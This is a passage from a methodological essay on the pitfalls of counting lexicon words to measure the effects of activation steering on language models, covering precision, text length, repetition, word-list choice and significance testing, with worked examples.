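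Hits rose by half, from 20 to 30, but both sets contain 15 expressions of fear (20 × 0.75 and 30 × 0.50). The steering made the model more apologetic but not more fearful. This could easily happen if the steering vector had encoded the word "afraid" from its example texts.

Checking the lexicon only on unsteered text would not reveal a drop in precision under steering. A researcher who found a precision of 75 percent on that text and applied it to both conditions would estimate 15 expressions of fear before steering and 22.5 after. Such a drop is plausible, since Ward and colleagues found one for "wait".

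The error can also hide a real effect. If both conditions had 20 hits, but precision rose from 50 to 75 percent because real fear replaced some of the polite formulas, expressions of fear would have risen from 10 to 15 while the count stayed at 20.

### Whether the errors average out

Defenders of word counts can reasonably reply that they don't need every hit to be right, because they want to compare averages over large amounts of text. *From Tweets to Polls* (O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues, 2010) argues that with enough measurements the errors "will cancel out".

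They had some evidence for this. From a collection of a billion tweets, they took those that mentioned jobs and divided the number with a positive word by the number with a negative word. Their lexicon listed the noun "will" as positive, and since the program did not distinguish parts of speech, the verb "will" caused thousands of false hits. Still, the ratio, averaged over 15 days, had a correlation of 0.73 with a Gallup poll of economic confidence. Removing "will" and several other frequent mismatches had little effect.

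But each false hit adds to the count, so false hits do not cancel each other out. A larger sample brings the hit rate closer to its long-run value, which still includes the false hits. The verb "will" probably did little harm because people use it about as often in one month as in the next, so it raised the ratio by a similar amount throughout and left its changes over time mostly intact. O'Connor and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that errors are a problem if they correlate with something relevant to public opinion, for example because some groups speak dialects that are harder to analyze.

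Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues (2020) ran into this problem in *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter*, which used more than a billion tweets to compare the language of 1,208 US counties with residents' survey answers. Residents tended to report lower life satisfaction in counties where tweets contained more of LIWC's positive emotion words (a correlation of −0.21). Three words, "lol", "love" and "good", made up about a quarter of the positive emotion words counted. "Lol" can signal irony or flirting as well as amusement, and all three were more common in counties with lower incomes and lower well-being. Removing them changed the correlation between the positive emotion score and happiness from −0.13 to 0.13.

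Some of that improvement was inevitable, because the researchers removed words they had already found to have the wrong correlation. The results do show that, even with a huge sample, a result can be in the wrong direction when the use of words varies with what the researcher is comparing. They do not show that people in poorer counties used "love" insincerely.

Steering experiments compare two conditions, so the relevant question is how steering affects the false hits. The 20 and 30 hits from the invented experiment are compatible with very different changes in the number of true hits:

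| What happens to the false hits | True hits before | True hits after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| They rise from 5 to 15 | 15 | 15 | none |
| They rise in proportion to all hits (precision stays at 75%) | 15 | 22.5 | 50% |
| Their number stays at 5 | 15 | 25 | 67% |

If the number of false hits stays the same, the difference in hits is correct, so 10 more hits mean 10 more expressions of fear. But the percentage change is too low, because the baseline count includes false hits. If precision stays the same, the percentage change is correct and the difference is too high. Neither condition holds in the first row, where the apparent effect is entirely due to false hits.

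The researcher cannot find out which row is true by collecting more text, and doing so can make a wrong conclusion look better supported. A difference between 20 and 30 hits could easily be due to chance. With ten times as much text, the same rates would give 200 and 300 hits, and if hits occur independently, chance would produce a difference that large less than once in 10,000 experiments. If the first row is true, the researcher would then have a highly significant result even though fear had not increased.

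The argument that false hits average out is most convincing when they come from words that steering has no reason to affect. For example, "numb*" also matches "number", but "number" will probably appear about equally often in steered and unsteered texts that answer the same arithmetic questions. The argument is least convincing when the steering vector itself promotes the words that produce false hits, as with "afraid". If the vector has a side effect on how a word is used, that effect can recur throughout the steered text and will not average out. Reading a random sample of hits from each condition can reveal such a shift.

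## Word frequency, text length and repetition

A count can mislead even if every hit has its intended meaning, because it also depends on how common the listed words are, how long the texts are and how often the model repeats itself.

### A few common words can decide the total

In the 12.7 million Facebook posts that Schwartz and colleagues used, the fifteen most frequent entries on LIWC's positive emotion list had about 5.26 million hits. "Love" and "like" made up 30 percent of those hits, and adding "good", "friend*" and "happy" brings the share to 56 percent. "Thank" ranked fifteenth, ahead of roughly 390 other entries. A 21 percent increase in "like" would add as many hits as doubling "thank".

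The number of entries on a list can therefore be a misleading guide to how many hits it gets. Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2015), in *Reply to Garcia et al*, count 407 positive and 500 negative entries in LIWC. Yet on Facebook the fifteen most frequent positive entries had 3.3 times as many hits as the fifteen most frequent negative ones. Dodds and colleagues were defending their finding that, in ten languages, the words people use most tend to be positive. Their critics had relied partly on word lists compiled by experts. Dodds and colleagues reply that an average over such a list is no evidence about language in general, because the experts did not choose the words by how often people use them.

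The two sides also disagreed about whether common words are rated happier than rare ones. The critics' word list for Google Books, which covered common words well but rarer words patchily, gave a correlation of 0.105 between a word's happiness rating and the logarithm of its frequency. Dodds and colleagues used the frequency ranks of the 5,000 most common words and found a correlation of −0.042. Common words are slightly happier in both analyses, so the dispute is about the size of a small effect. Dodds and colleagues stress that the correlations have opposite signs, but this is only because the most common word has the lowest rank number.

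The same point applies to checking a lexicon word by word. Suppose 98 words in a 100-word list have a precision of 90 percent and the other two have a precision of 50 percent. The average over the list is 89 percent. But if those two words supply 30 percent of the hits, the precision of the count is 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 90, or 78 percent.

### Breaking the total down by word

A researcher can see which words are responsible for a change by listing each word's contribution. For a hit rate this takes only subtraction. Here are invented results for the cheerfulness lexicon, in hits per 10,000 words:

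| Entry | Unsteered | Steered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| love* | 40 | 62 | +22 |
| happy | 20 | 21 | +1 |
| glad | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| joy* | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| smil* | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 80 | 104 | +24 |

The total rises by 30 percent. Without "love*" it would rise from 40 to 42, or 5 percent. Repeating the calculation with each entry left out in turn is a quick way to check whether a result depends on one word.

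A word-shift graph shows the same breakdown as a bar chart, with the largest contributions at the top. *Generalized Word Shift Graphs* (2020) extends the method to many kinds of text measure and recommends it for finding measurement errors as well as for presenting results. It also works for lexicons that score words on a scale. One such lexicon, labMT, rates "beautiful" 7.92 and "garbage" 3.18 on a scale from 1 to 9. *Gauging the happiness benefit of US urban parks through Twitter* uses it to compute the average happiness of a set of tweets, with each word's rating h weighted by its frequency f:

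average happiness = Σ(h × f) / Σf

If p is a word's share of all the scored words, its contribution to the difference between steered and unsteered text is

(h − average happiness of unsteered text) × (p in steered text − p in unsteered text)

These contributions add up to the whole difference. A happy word can raise the average by becoming more common, and an unhappy word can raise it by becoming rarer. Dodds and colleagues complain that researchers often publish summary scores without showing which words produced them, and urge readers to question such work.

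A result may still be correct when one word accounts for most of the count. A model steered toward weddings, for example, should say "wedding" more than "honeymoon". But the result is then evidence about that word, and the researcher should read its hits in context. Deleting the word after seeing the result is risky, because a researcher who tries enough deletions can usually find one that gives the desired answer. Reporting the result with and without each word avoids having to choose which words to delete.

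### Longer texts are more likely to contain a hit

The any-hit score has a different weakness. Suppose each token in a text has the same probability r of being a hit, independently of all other tokens. A text of n tokens then has no hit with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

In the wedding-word experiment by Turner and colleagues, about 2 percent of the unsteered completions had a hit at a length of 40 tokens. This corresponds to an r of about 0.0005, or one hit in 2,000 tokens. With the same r, longer texts would score much higher:

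| Length in tokens | 40 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-hit score | 2% | 5% | 18% | 40% |

If steering made a model write 800 tokens instead of 400, the score would rise from 18 to 33 percent even though no listed word had become more likely at any point. Steering that shortens texts lowers the score. Cheng and colleagues found that steering toward confidence cut reasoning by about 1,300 tokens, which by itself would reduce the share of solutions that contain "wait".

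Long texts also make strong and weak effects harder to tell apart. A steered model with an any-hit score of 90 percent at 40 tokens would score practically 100 percent at 400 tokens, and a model with a fifth of its hit rate would score 99 percent.

The independence assumption is wrong for real text. A writer who has used a word once is likely to use it again, because the text is probably about something related. Linguists call this tendency burstiness, and *Variation of word frequencies in Russian literary texts* (2015) finds it more pronounced for rarer words. Burstiness makes the any-hit score grow more slowly with length. Suppose only 5 percent of the completions are about weddings, and 40 percent of those have a hit within the first 40 tokens, while the other completions never have one. The score at 40 tokens is again 2 percent, but at 400 tokens it is only about 5 percent, because nearly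 all the wedding texts have a hit by then and the others still have none. As long as each text's hit rate stays constant throughout, the score at 400 tokens can't exceed 18 percent.

Researchers can't correct for length with the formula alone, because they would need to know how strongly the hits cluster. It is safer to cut all texts to the same number of tokens before scoring them, or to compare only texts of similar length.

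Hit rates also depend on length when the hits occur in a fixed place. If every reply opens with "I'm happy to help", that phrase gives a 100-word reply a hit rate of 1 percent and a 50-word reply a hit rate of 2 percent. Steering that only made the replies shorter would appear to make them happier. Cutting every reply to its first 50 words would remove this difference but also discard anything that appears only at the end.

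### Words in the same text are not independent observations

Burstiness also affects significance tests. *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt et al., 2016) compared male and female novelists in 409 fiction texts from the British National Corpus. The name "Matilda" appeared 408 times in the men's texts and 169 times in the women's. A chi-squared test, which treats each word as an independent draw, gives p < 0.0001 for this difference. But all 408 occurrences in the men's texts came from a single book. With each text treated as one observation, the difference was not significant (p = 0.44 with Welch's t-test).

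Very common words can mislead in the same way. The men used "I" about 4 percent more often than the women, and a chi-squared test of that difference gave a p-value that rounds to zero. A bootstrap test, which repeatedly draws whole texts at random to see how much the frequencies vary, gave a p-value of 0.52.

Lijffijt and colleagues measured how often this happens by randomly splitting 400 of the texts into two groups of 200, and repeating this 500 times. Since the groups differed only by chance, a correct test should give p-values below 0.05 in about 5 percent of the splits, below 0.10 in about 10 percent, and so on. Of the 3,302 words they checked, 57.6 percent had p-values that departed from this pattern with the chi-squared test and 65 percent with the log-likelihood test, both of which treat words as independent. With three tests that treat texts as the observations, between 3.6 and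 4.8 percent of the words did, and these were rare or very unevenly spread.

The researchers then removed any clustering by distributing individual words at random instead of whole texts. The chi-squared test no longer produced too many low p-values for any word, and the log-likelihood test did so for only 3.9 percent of words. The tests work when their assumption holds, but ordinary text violates it. Mildenberger (2023) observes in *Assessing keyness using permutation tests* that linguists know well how unevenly words are spread but routinely ignore the consequences when they compare word frequencies.

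The minimum correction in a steering experiment is to compute one score per completion and compare those scores. This is often not enough, because completions of the same prompt resemble each other. For example, a researcher might use ten prompts and sample 20 completions per prompt in each condition. Nine of the prompts each yield 10 hits both with and without steering. The tenth, about a friend's engagement, yields 10 hits without steering and 60 with it, so the total rises from 100 to 150. A test that treats the hits as independent gives p = 0.002, while a paired t-test on the ten per-prompt differences gives p = 0.34.

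A permutation test by prompt needs fewer assumptions. For each prompt, the researcher subtracts the average count without steering from the average count with steering. If steering had no effect, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. With ten prompts, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to assign the signs. The p-value is the share of these in which the average difference is at least as far from zero as the observed one. If steering raised the count for all ten prompts, p is 2/1,024, or 0.002. With five prompts, the lowest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.06, however many completions the researcher generates.

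Whether to test by completion or by prompt depends on the claim. Many completions of one prompt, as in the wedding experiment, are enough for a claim about that prompt. A claim about prompts in general requires a sample of prompts, no matter how many completions each prompt has.

### Comparing rare and common words

A researcher may also want to find the words that steering affected most, including words not listed in advance. Subtracting one text's word frequencies from another's is a poor way to find them, because some words are so common that small random variations in their use produce large differences. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) compared what Democrats and Republicans in the US Senate said about abortion. With subtraction, the most distinctive words included "to" for Democrats and "the" for Republicans.

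Ratios have the opposite problem of giving too much weight to rare words. The odds that a Republican would use a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those for a Democrat, but the ratio for "April" was 7.4, even though "baby" seems more informative. A few occurrences of a rare word can produce an extreme ratio, and a word that only one party used has an infinite one.

Monroe and colleagues recommend a log-odds ratio that takes both problems into account. Let y₁ and y₀ be a word's hits in the steered and unsteered text, and n₁ and n₀ the total numbers of words. The method adds a imaginary occurrences of the word to each text, out of A imaginary words in total, in proportion to how common the word is in some larger collection. These imaginary occurrences are the prior. The log-odds ratio is

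δ = log[(y₁ + a) / (n₁ + A − y₁ − a)] − log[(y₀ + a) / (n₀ + A − y₀ − a)]

and dividing it by its approximate standard error gives a z-score:

z = δ / √(1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₀ + a))

The prior pulls the estimates for rare words toward zero, and the standard error is large for words with few occurrences. In the following invented example, both texts have 100,000 words and the prior has 10,000, with a set to 15, 0.5 and 0.1:

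| Word | Unsteered | Steered | Difference | Ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 150 | 200 | 50 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| delighted | 5 | 40 | 35 | 8 | 4.4 |
| euphoric | 0 | 4 | 4 | infinite | 1.2 |

Ranking the words by difference would put "good" first, and ranking them by ratio would put "euphoric" first, but the evidence of a change is strongest for "delighted". In the Senate speeches, using an informative prior replaced "the", "of" and "be" among the top Republican words with words such as "infant" and "brutal".

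Researchers often delete common words in advance because they tend to be uninformative. Monroe and colleagues argue against this because such words sometimes matter. In debates about abortion, for example, "her" is clearly political. For a model steered toward self-disclosure, "I" and "my" could be among the most important words.

The method still treats each word as an independent draw, so it doesn't correct for clustering. One completion that repeats "Matilda" 400 times would give that name a very high z-score. The z-scores are useful for ranking words, but significance tests should again treat the completion or the prompt as the unit.

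### When steering makes the model repeat itself

Steering can cause extreme clustering, because strong steering often makes a model repeat itself. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian measured this repetition in *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025, final version 2026), using summaries of chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They steered thirteen models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters at strengths from −5 to 5, and usually generated 250 summaries per setting. They built most vectors from 100 pairs of texts meant to differ only in the target property.

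They measured each of the four target properties in at least two ways:

- For topic, one score was the share of tokens that match the topic's most typical words. A second gave weight to the typical words present in the summary, after reducing each to its base form. A third came from a statistical topic model.
- For sentiment, they used VADER, a lexicon with rules for negation and intensity, and a trained classifier.
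- For toxicity, they used two trained classifiers.
- For readability, they used two models trained to predict how difficult a text is.

Distinct-2 measures repetition as the number of different pairs of neighboring words divided by the total number of pairs. The sentence "I am happy and I am happy and I am happy" has ten pairs, of which four are different, so its Distinct-2 is 0.4. Three of its 11 words are "happy", a hit rate of 27 percent.

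Steering changed topic, sentiment and readability in the intended direction, and the changes grew with steering strength up to a point. To check their automatic measures, Braun and colleagues had a model judge rate some of the summaries, apparently ones steered for readability:

| Steering strength | Distinct-2 | Fluency (judge) | Faithfulness to source (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
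| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Repetition increased slightly at low steering strengths and sharply between strengths of 1 and 2. Llama 8B's text maintained its quality up to a strength of about 1.5 when steered for sentiment, but only up to about 1 for toxicity. Larger models could be steered more strongly before quality declined.

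The topic scores suggest how repetition can inflate a count. In the smallest Llama model, raising the steering strength from 0 to 2 doubled the share of topic tokens, from 0.06 to 0.12. The score based on which typical words were present rose by only 38 percent, from 0.21 to 0.29. If that score registers each word once per summary, as its description suggests, part of the doubling may come from the model repeating the same topic words. At a strength of 5, the topic scores of Llama 8B fell because the text had broken down, so degenerate text does not always raise the count.

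Toxicity is the clearest case, because the models barely produced toxic text until the steering was strong enough to damage the text. At high strength, the smallest Llama model repeated a single swear word instead of summarizing an article about energy bills. Steered in the opposite direction, it produced a rambling text full of "positive", "supportive" and "happy". This text would score high on a count of positive words, although it is useless as a summary. Trained classifiers do not necessarily solve the problem, because they can disagree. At a strength of 2, two toxicity classifiers gave this model's summaries average scores of 0.27 and 0.04.

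A few repetitive texts can greatly raise the average number of hits. Suppose 100 unsteered completions have one hit each. With steering, 95 still have one hit, but five turn into repetitive loops with 50 hits each. The total rises from 100 to 345, so the average rises from 1 to 3.45 hits per completion. The share of completions with at least one hit stays at 100 percent, and the median stays at one hit. Counting each listed word at most once per text also limits the effect of loops.

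### What decoding penalties and coherence filters do to counts

Researchers can discourage repetition while the model is writing by applying a frequency penalty. Turner and colleagues used a penalty of 1, which multiplies the odds of choosing a token by about 0.37 for each earlier use of it. If "wedding" would otherwise have a 20 percent chance of coming next, one earlier use reduces this to about 8 percent and three earlier uses to about 1 percent.

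The same repetition penalty usually affects steered text more than unsteered text, because steered text has more repeated target words to suppress. This shrinks the difference in raw counts. A rule that forbids the model to repeat any sequence of, say, four tokens would stop an exact loop, but the model could still use "carrot" in every sentence as long as the surrounding words changed. A count therefore depends on both the steering vector and the decoding settings, and may change considerably with either.

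Incoherent texts can also be discarded before counting, which removes the hits from loops but introduces selection. Suppose 40 of 100 steered completions are incoherent, and 30 of the remaining 60 contain a hit. The filtered any-hit score is 50 percent, but only 30 percent of all attempts produced a coherent text with a hit. The remaining texts may also be the ones that steering affected least. Reporting how many texts the filter removed in each condition, and what share of all attempts were both coherent and on target, shows how much filtering changed the result.

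*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* requires an average coherence score of at least 75. A set of texts can meet that minimum even if a minority of them are broken. For example, if 80 percent of the texts score 90 and the rest score 15, the average is exactly 75. The broken 20 percent could still supply most of the hits.

A filter based on repetition can also remove good texts. Braun and colleagues found that summaries in simpler language repeat more words because they use a smaller vocabulary, so a strict limit on Distinct-2 would discard some of the summaries in which steering for readability had worked. A text can also pass every fluency and repetition check and still be wrong. The researchers compared 25 summaries per setting with the source articles. For the smallest Llama model, 4 summaries contradicted the source without steering, and 9 did with positive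 sentiment steering at a strength of 1.5. The sample is too small to rule out chance, but Braun and colleagues also describe summaries in which the model invented good news to fit the tone. A word count would correctly register the positive words in such a summary, and no coherence filter would remove them because the text is readable.

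## How the choice of words shapes the result

A word count depends on which words the researcher thought to include. King, Lam and Roberts, in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, asked 43 people, mostly political science students, for keywords that would pick out posts about Obamacare from 10,000 tweets containing "healthcare". The median list had eight words, and no two people wrote the same list. Together they named 149 different words, 66 percent of which appeared on only one person's list. In a similar task about the Boston Marathon bombings, the figure was 59 percent.

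King and colleagues then used each list about the bombings to retrieve tweets, which they scored with a fixed sentiment dictionary. Depending on the list, the average sentiment was strongly negative, slightly negative, or positive. The lists with positive averages had picked up expressions of community spirit. Steering researchers face a similar choice of words, although they use their lists to score texts rather than select them. A researcher who counts "sorry" and "unfortunately" as signs of caution may find an effect where one who counts "might" and "perhaps" finds none.

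The participants probably knew most of the words they left out. King and colleagues cite memory research showing that having a few items of a set in mind makes it harder to recall the rest, although people still recognize the missing items when they see them. This suggests that researchers should choose words from a long list of candidates instead of relying on recall.

### Five ways to build a list

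The most direct method is to have experts choose the words. Experts tend to omit expressions that don't come to mind and include words that look right in isolation but usually mean something else in the texts. Starting from the texts helps with both problems. To build a list of negative words for finance, Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, examined every word that occurred in at least 5 percent of a large collection of US companies' annual reports and considered its most likely use there. Their list has 2,337 words. Most of the rarer ones are inflections of more common words, so the method still misses unusual expressions.

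Crowd ratings combine the judgments of many people instead of relying on an expert. NRC EmoLex, the emotion lexicon that Niranjan and colleagues used, was crowdsourced. Combining ratings reduces the influence of any one person's habits. But people who see a word on its own tend to judge the first sense that occurs to them, and they can't rate words they aren't shown.

Another method automatically expands a small list of seed words. De Smedt and Daelemans started with 1,100 hand-rated Dutch adjectives from product reviews and expanded them to 5,500 words, using the contexts in which words occur and a database that links words by meaning. Matching words by context can add opposites to the list, since "good" and "bad" fit into many of the same sentences. Expansion also tends to miss expressions that don't resemble any seed, so a list grown from cheerful adjectives may never include "can't wait".

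Researchers can also extract words from labelled text by comparing texts that have the property with texts that lack it. García, Hu and Rohrer (2022), in *The colour of finance words*, used stock price reactions as the labels. They used cross-validation to check the selected words on held-back data, because searching through thousands of words will otherwise pick up chance patterns. Their lists predicted price movements in new data better than Loughran and McDonald's approach did.

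Extraction finds words that nobody would have recalled, but it also picks up any word that happens to appear with the label. King and colleagues tested a program that suggests keywords in this way. Without human input, its suggestions for the Boston bombings included "made" and the stem "peopl", and it put "tsarnaev", the bombers' surname, among the words for other topics. They intended a person to pick from the program's suggestions, which makes use of people's ability to recognize relevant words.

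If a researcher picks the words that best distinguish steered from unsteered completions and then counts them in the same completions, the count will be higher in the steered text even if the steering vector did nothing. This happens because the researcher selected words that were more frequent there by chance. Counting the words in a fresh set of completions solves this problem. But a difference in the fresh set only shows that steering consistently changes the model's vocabulary, and the researcher still has to show that this vocabulary expresses the target behavior.

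A language model can also write the list. It can produce hundreds of candidates in seconds, including many that a person would not recall. But unless the researcher supplies sample texts, it has no information about how the steered model writes, so its list will probably favor typical vocabulary and omit indirect ways of expressing the property. The list might also share many words with the examples used to make the steering vector if the same model wrote both. A list by GPT-4 would carry this risk for the vector that Niranjan and colleagues used, because GPT-4 wrote most of their examples.

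### Using a list outside its field

A word list can work well for one kind of text and badly for another. Loughran and McDonald took a widely used Harvard list of negative words, which came out of psychology and sociology, and added inflected forms to bring it to 4,187 words. They counted hits in 50,115 annual reports filed between 1994 and 2008, and classified 73.8 percent of them as words that are not typically negative in finance. "Tax" and "costs" were the two most frequent. "Vice" was also common, usually as part of "vice president". The percentage depends on their judgment of what each word usually means in such reports, since they did not read each hit in context.

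Some words counted as negative, such as "costs", mainly add noise to the count. Others can create false findings because they are tied to a company's industry. "Cancer" was the tenth most common word counted as negative in drug companies' reports, and "mine" made up more than a quarter of the negative words counted in one mining company's 1999 report. A difference in subject between industries could therefore look like a difference in tone.

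When Loughran and McDonald sorted the reports by the share of words on their own list, companies whose reports scored as more negative had lower stock returns in the days after filing. They found no such pattern with the Harvard list, even though the two lists' scores had a correlation of 0.70. Two lists can therefore produce highly correlated scores and still lead to different conclusions.

The correlation with returns was weak for both lists, at −0.021 for the researchers' own list and −0.004 for the Harvard list. The two lists gave broadly similar results once the researchers reduced the weight of very common words, so a few frequent words may explain much of the disagreement.

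The same thing could happen in a steering experiment with programming questions. A general list of negative words might include "error", "fail" and "kill", which are also ordinary technical terms. If steering made the model explain more of its code, the count of negative words could rise without any change in tone.

Lists can also go out of date. *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts* finds that the negative words on Loughran and McDonald's list have become less negative over time.

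*The Validity of Sentiment Analysis* (2021) compares several methods on Dutch headlines about the economy. Trained coders and crowd coders did best, followed by machine learning. None of the many dictionaries came close to acceptable validity. Headlines contain few words for a dictionary to match, so the results might differ for longer texts, but they are a strong argument against assuming that a published dictionary will work.

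### Thirty-seven scores for the same news

When many lists are available, a researcher can also choose the one that gives the desired answer. Chan, Bajjalieh and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Four best practices for measuring news sentiment using ‘off-the-shelf’ dictionaries*. They used eight dictionaries to calculate 37 scores for 2.2 million New York Times articles from 1980 to 2006. Some of the dictionaries were built for other purposes, such as measuring moral language, but earlier studies had used most of the scores to measure news sentiment.

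The scores were only weakly correlated, with a median correlation of 0.067 between pairs of positive scores and 0.096 between pairs of negative ones. Yet the positive and negative scores from one dictionary, the General Inquirer, had a correlation of 0.85. Both were raw counts, and long articles contain more words of either kind.

Chan and colleagues then used each score to test the same hypothesis, that unusually positive or negative news is followed by unusually high or low approval of the US president. They used a Granger causality test, which checks whether adding past values of one series improves predictions of a second series made from the second's own past values. Nine of the 37 scores gave a p-value below 0.05. If there were no relationship, about two would do so by chance on average (37 × 0.05 = 1.85).

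Article length probably explains much of the excess, because length alone also predicted approval. Six of the nine significant scores did not adjust for length, and five of those six lost significance when the researchers divided them by length. The sixth counts words related to harm. Most of these words, such as "war" and "attack", describe events rather than the tone of the coverage, and earlier research had linked conflicts to presidential approval.

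The experiment shows that a researcher could have defended either conclusion with an established dictionary. Chan and colleagues call this risk "dictionary shopping", after patients who visit one doctor after another until they hear the opinion they want. The experiment can't show which scores were wrong, because nobody knows the right answer to the question about approval.

### A list built for its own domain

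Most of these failures involve borrowed lists. Haselmayer and Jenny (2016), in *Sentiment analysis of political communication*, show that a list can do much better in the domain it was built for. They wanted to measure negativity in Austrian politics and took sentences from press releases, parliamentary debates and news reports. They used common negative words to find sentences likely to be negative, then drew a random sample of about 13,000 from them. Ten online coders rated each sentence from 0 (not negative) to 4 (very strongly negative).

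Each word's score is the average rating of the sentences that contain it. If a word occurred in three sentences with average ratings of 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5, its score would be 3.0. This method lets people judge words in context, but it gives high scores to neutral words that often appear in negative sentences. Haselmayer and Jenny therefore removed names, very common words and known positive words. They also dropped 24,511 words that occurred in only one sentence, because one sentence's rating is weak evidence about a word. This left 5,001 words, and the coding cost about 2,000 euros.

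To score a new sentence, they used its most negative listed word, with adjustments for negation and for intensifiers such as "very". They compared the results with their own ratings of 200 sentences and with two general German lists:

| List | Negative words | Sentences with a match | Correlation with expert ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haselmayer and Jenny | 5,001 | 84% | 0.65 |
| SentiWS | 1,818 | 31% | 0.19 |
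| Momtazi | 1,074 | 46% | 0.13 |

This is good evidence that the political list works for these texts. It is weaker evidence that the list's domain made the difference, because the political list is also much longer and the other two are translations from English. The scoring rule also mattered, as the researchers tried eight ways of combining the ratings and got correlations from 0.38 to 0.65 on the same test sentences. Since they chose the best of these, 0.65 is probably a little too high.

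Treating sentences without a match as neutral lowered the correlation to 0.60. Some of those sentences expressed negativity through irony or a rhetorical question. The average rating of ten online coders correlated at 0.82 with the expert ratings, so people who read the sentences still did clearly better than the word list.

In a steering study, the word list's domain is the model's own answers to the kind of prompts used in the experiment. Chan and colleagues compare dictionaries to syringes, which are safer to use once than to reuse. But a custom list gives the researcher more freedom to choose words that favor the desired result. Loughran and McDonald acknowledge that the Harvard list has an advantage because researchers can't pick its words themselves.

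### When the vector and the list share words

Word counts can be partly circular as a test of steering, a problem that studies of newspapers don't have. Turner and colleagues built their wedding vector from the word "weddings", which was also one of the nine words they counted. If adding the vector simply makes the model more likely to write that word, the score will be high whether or not anything else has changed.

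The researcher can check for this by dividing the words into groups. "Wedding", "weddings" and "wed" are the prompt word and its closest relatives. "Marry", "married" and "marriage" are near-synonyms or forms of them, and "bride", "groom" and "honeymoon" are related nouns. The researcher can also add a group of words that are neither in the prompt nor on the original list, such as "vows", "bridesmaid", "bouquet" and "nuptials".

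A rise in the other groups is not enough by itself, however. A language model chooses each word in light of the words before it, so a text that already contains "wedding" is likely to go on to mention a bride. The researcher needs to know how many related words would appear if "wedding" were the only word that had been promoted. One way to find out is to leave the activations alone and raise the probability of "wedding", "weddings" and "wed" directly, until they appear in about as many completions as they do under steering. Here are invented any-hit scores for such an experiment:

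| Words | Neither | Direct boost | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| wedding, weddings, wed | 1% | 86% | 86% |
| marry, married, marriage | 1% | 15% | 45% |
| bride, groom, honeymoon | 0% | 12% | 38% |
| vows, bridesmaid, bouquet, nuptials | 0% | 10% | 33% |
| Any of the original nine | 2% | 90% | 90% |

The boost and steering produce the same nine-word score, but the words held out of the boost are about three times as common under steering as under the boost. Steering therefore did more than promote the prompt word.

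Researchers can also prevent the model from writing "wedding", "weddings" or "wed", and check whether steering still makes the other words more common.

These distinctions matter more for the claim that steering changed how the model approaches a subject than for the claim that the text is about weddings. A passage about a wedding has that topic even if a single promoted word led the model to write it. A purely circular result is unlikely in Turner and colleagues' experiment, because one of their tests on web pages found a broader effect on wedding vocabulary without using the list.

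When holding out words from the list, it is better to keep all forms of a word together, because a random split could put "wedding" in one half and "weddings" in the other. For a stricter test, researchers can keep close synonyms together too. They should also choose the held-out words before reading any steered completions, since otherwise they could easily pick words that happened to appear.

When the vector comes from many contrasting texts, overlap between those texts and the word list is harder to see. The researcher can search both sets of texts for every listed word, then either rewrite the texts or report the score without the shared words.

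The list can also influence the vector indirectly. If a researcher tries many layers and steering strengths and keeps the setting that produces the most hits, that setting is partly fitted to the list. Loughran and McDonald raise a similar concern that if a short list of the words that most affect stock prices were published, managers could learn to avoid them. In steering, the researcher can guard against this by choosing the layer and strength with one group of words and reporting the result for another.

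### Reporting only the categories that moved

Programs such as LIWC score many categories at once. Chan and colleagues count 64 in LIWC's 2007 dictionary. If steering had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁴) that at least one of the 64 categories had a p-value below 0.05.

A correction for multiple tests doesn't help if the researcher leaves out the tests that failed. Suppose six of the 64 categories have p-values below 0.05, and the researcher applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to those six alone. The limit for the largest p-value is then (6/6) × 0.05, or 0.05, so all six pass. The correction has to include every category the researcher looked at.

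LIWC's categories also overlap, so one word can count toward several of them. Increases in sadness, negative emotion and overall emotion may therefore look like three separate findings when the same few words produced all of them.

Steering often has real effects on vocabulary, so many word categories may change for reasons other than chance, but reporting only some of them is still misleading. For example, a vector meant to make a model supportive might increase its use of positive words, first-person pronouns, and words about death. A paper that reported only the positive words and pronouns would give a false picture of the effect. Researchers can also explain a change in almost any category after the fact. They could interpret more first-person pronouns as personal engagement, or fewer as attention to the user.

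A complete table of categories prevents this. It also helps to name in advance some categories that the steering should not affect. If a vector for emotional support makes words about food more frequent by as much as words about comfort, the change is probably not specific to support.

### Committing to a list and testing others

The simplest protection is to finalize the word list before generating the completions that will count as evidence. The researcher can use a separate pilot set to find candidate words and remove bad ones. The plan should then specify the words, matching rules, score, steering strength and main category. Publishing the plan in advance (preregistration) lets readers check that nothing changed later. If the researcher notices a missing word afterwards, they can report the result with and without it and state which version was planned.

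A fixed word list may still be an unlucky choice, so it helps to know how other reasonable lists would have performed. However, Chan and colleagues advise against testing one hypothesis with several dictionaries, even as a robustness check. The dictionaries may measure different things, and their scores may agree only because they share an error, such as sensitivity to text length.

This is a good reason not to treat each list as a separate test, but the researcher can still show how much the result depends on the words. They can base the significance test on one list named in advance and report the results for the others as a comparison, whatever those results are. All the lists should be meant to measure the same property, and the researcher should adjust every count for length in the same way.

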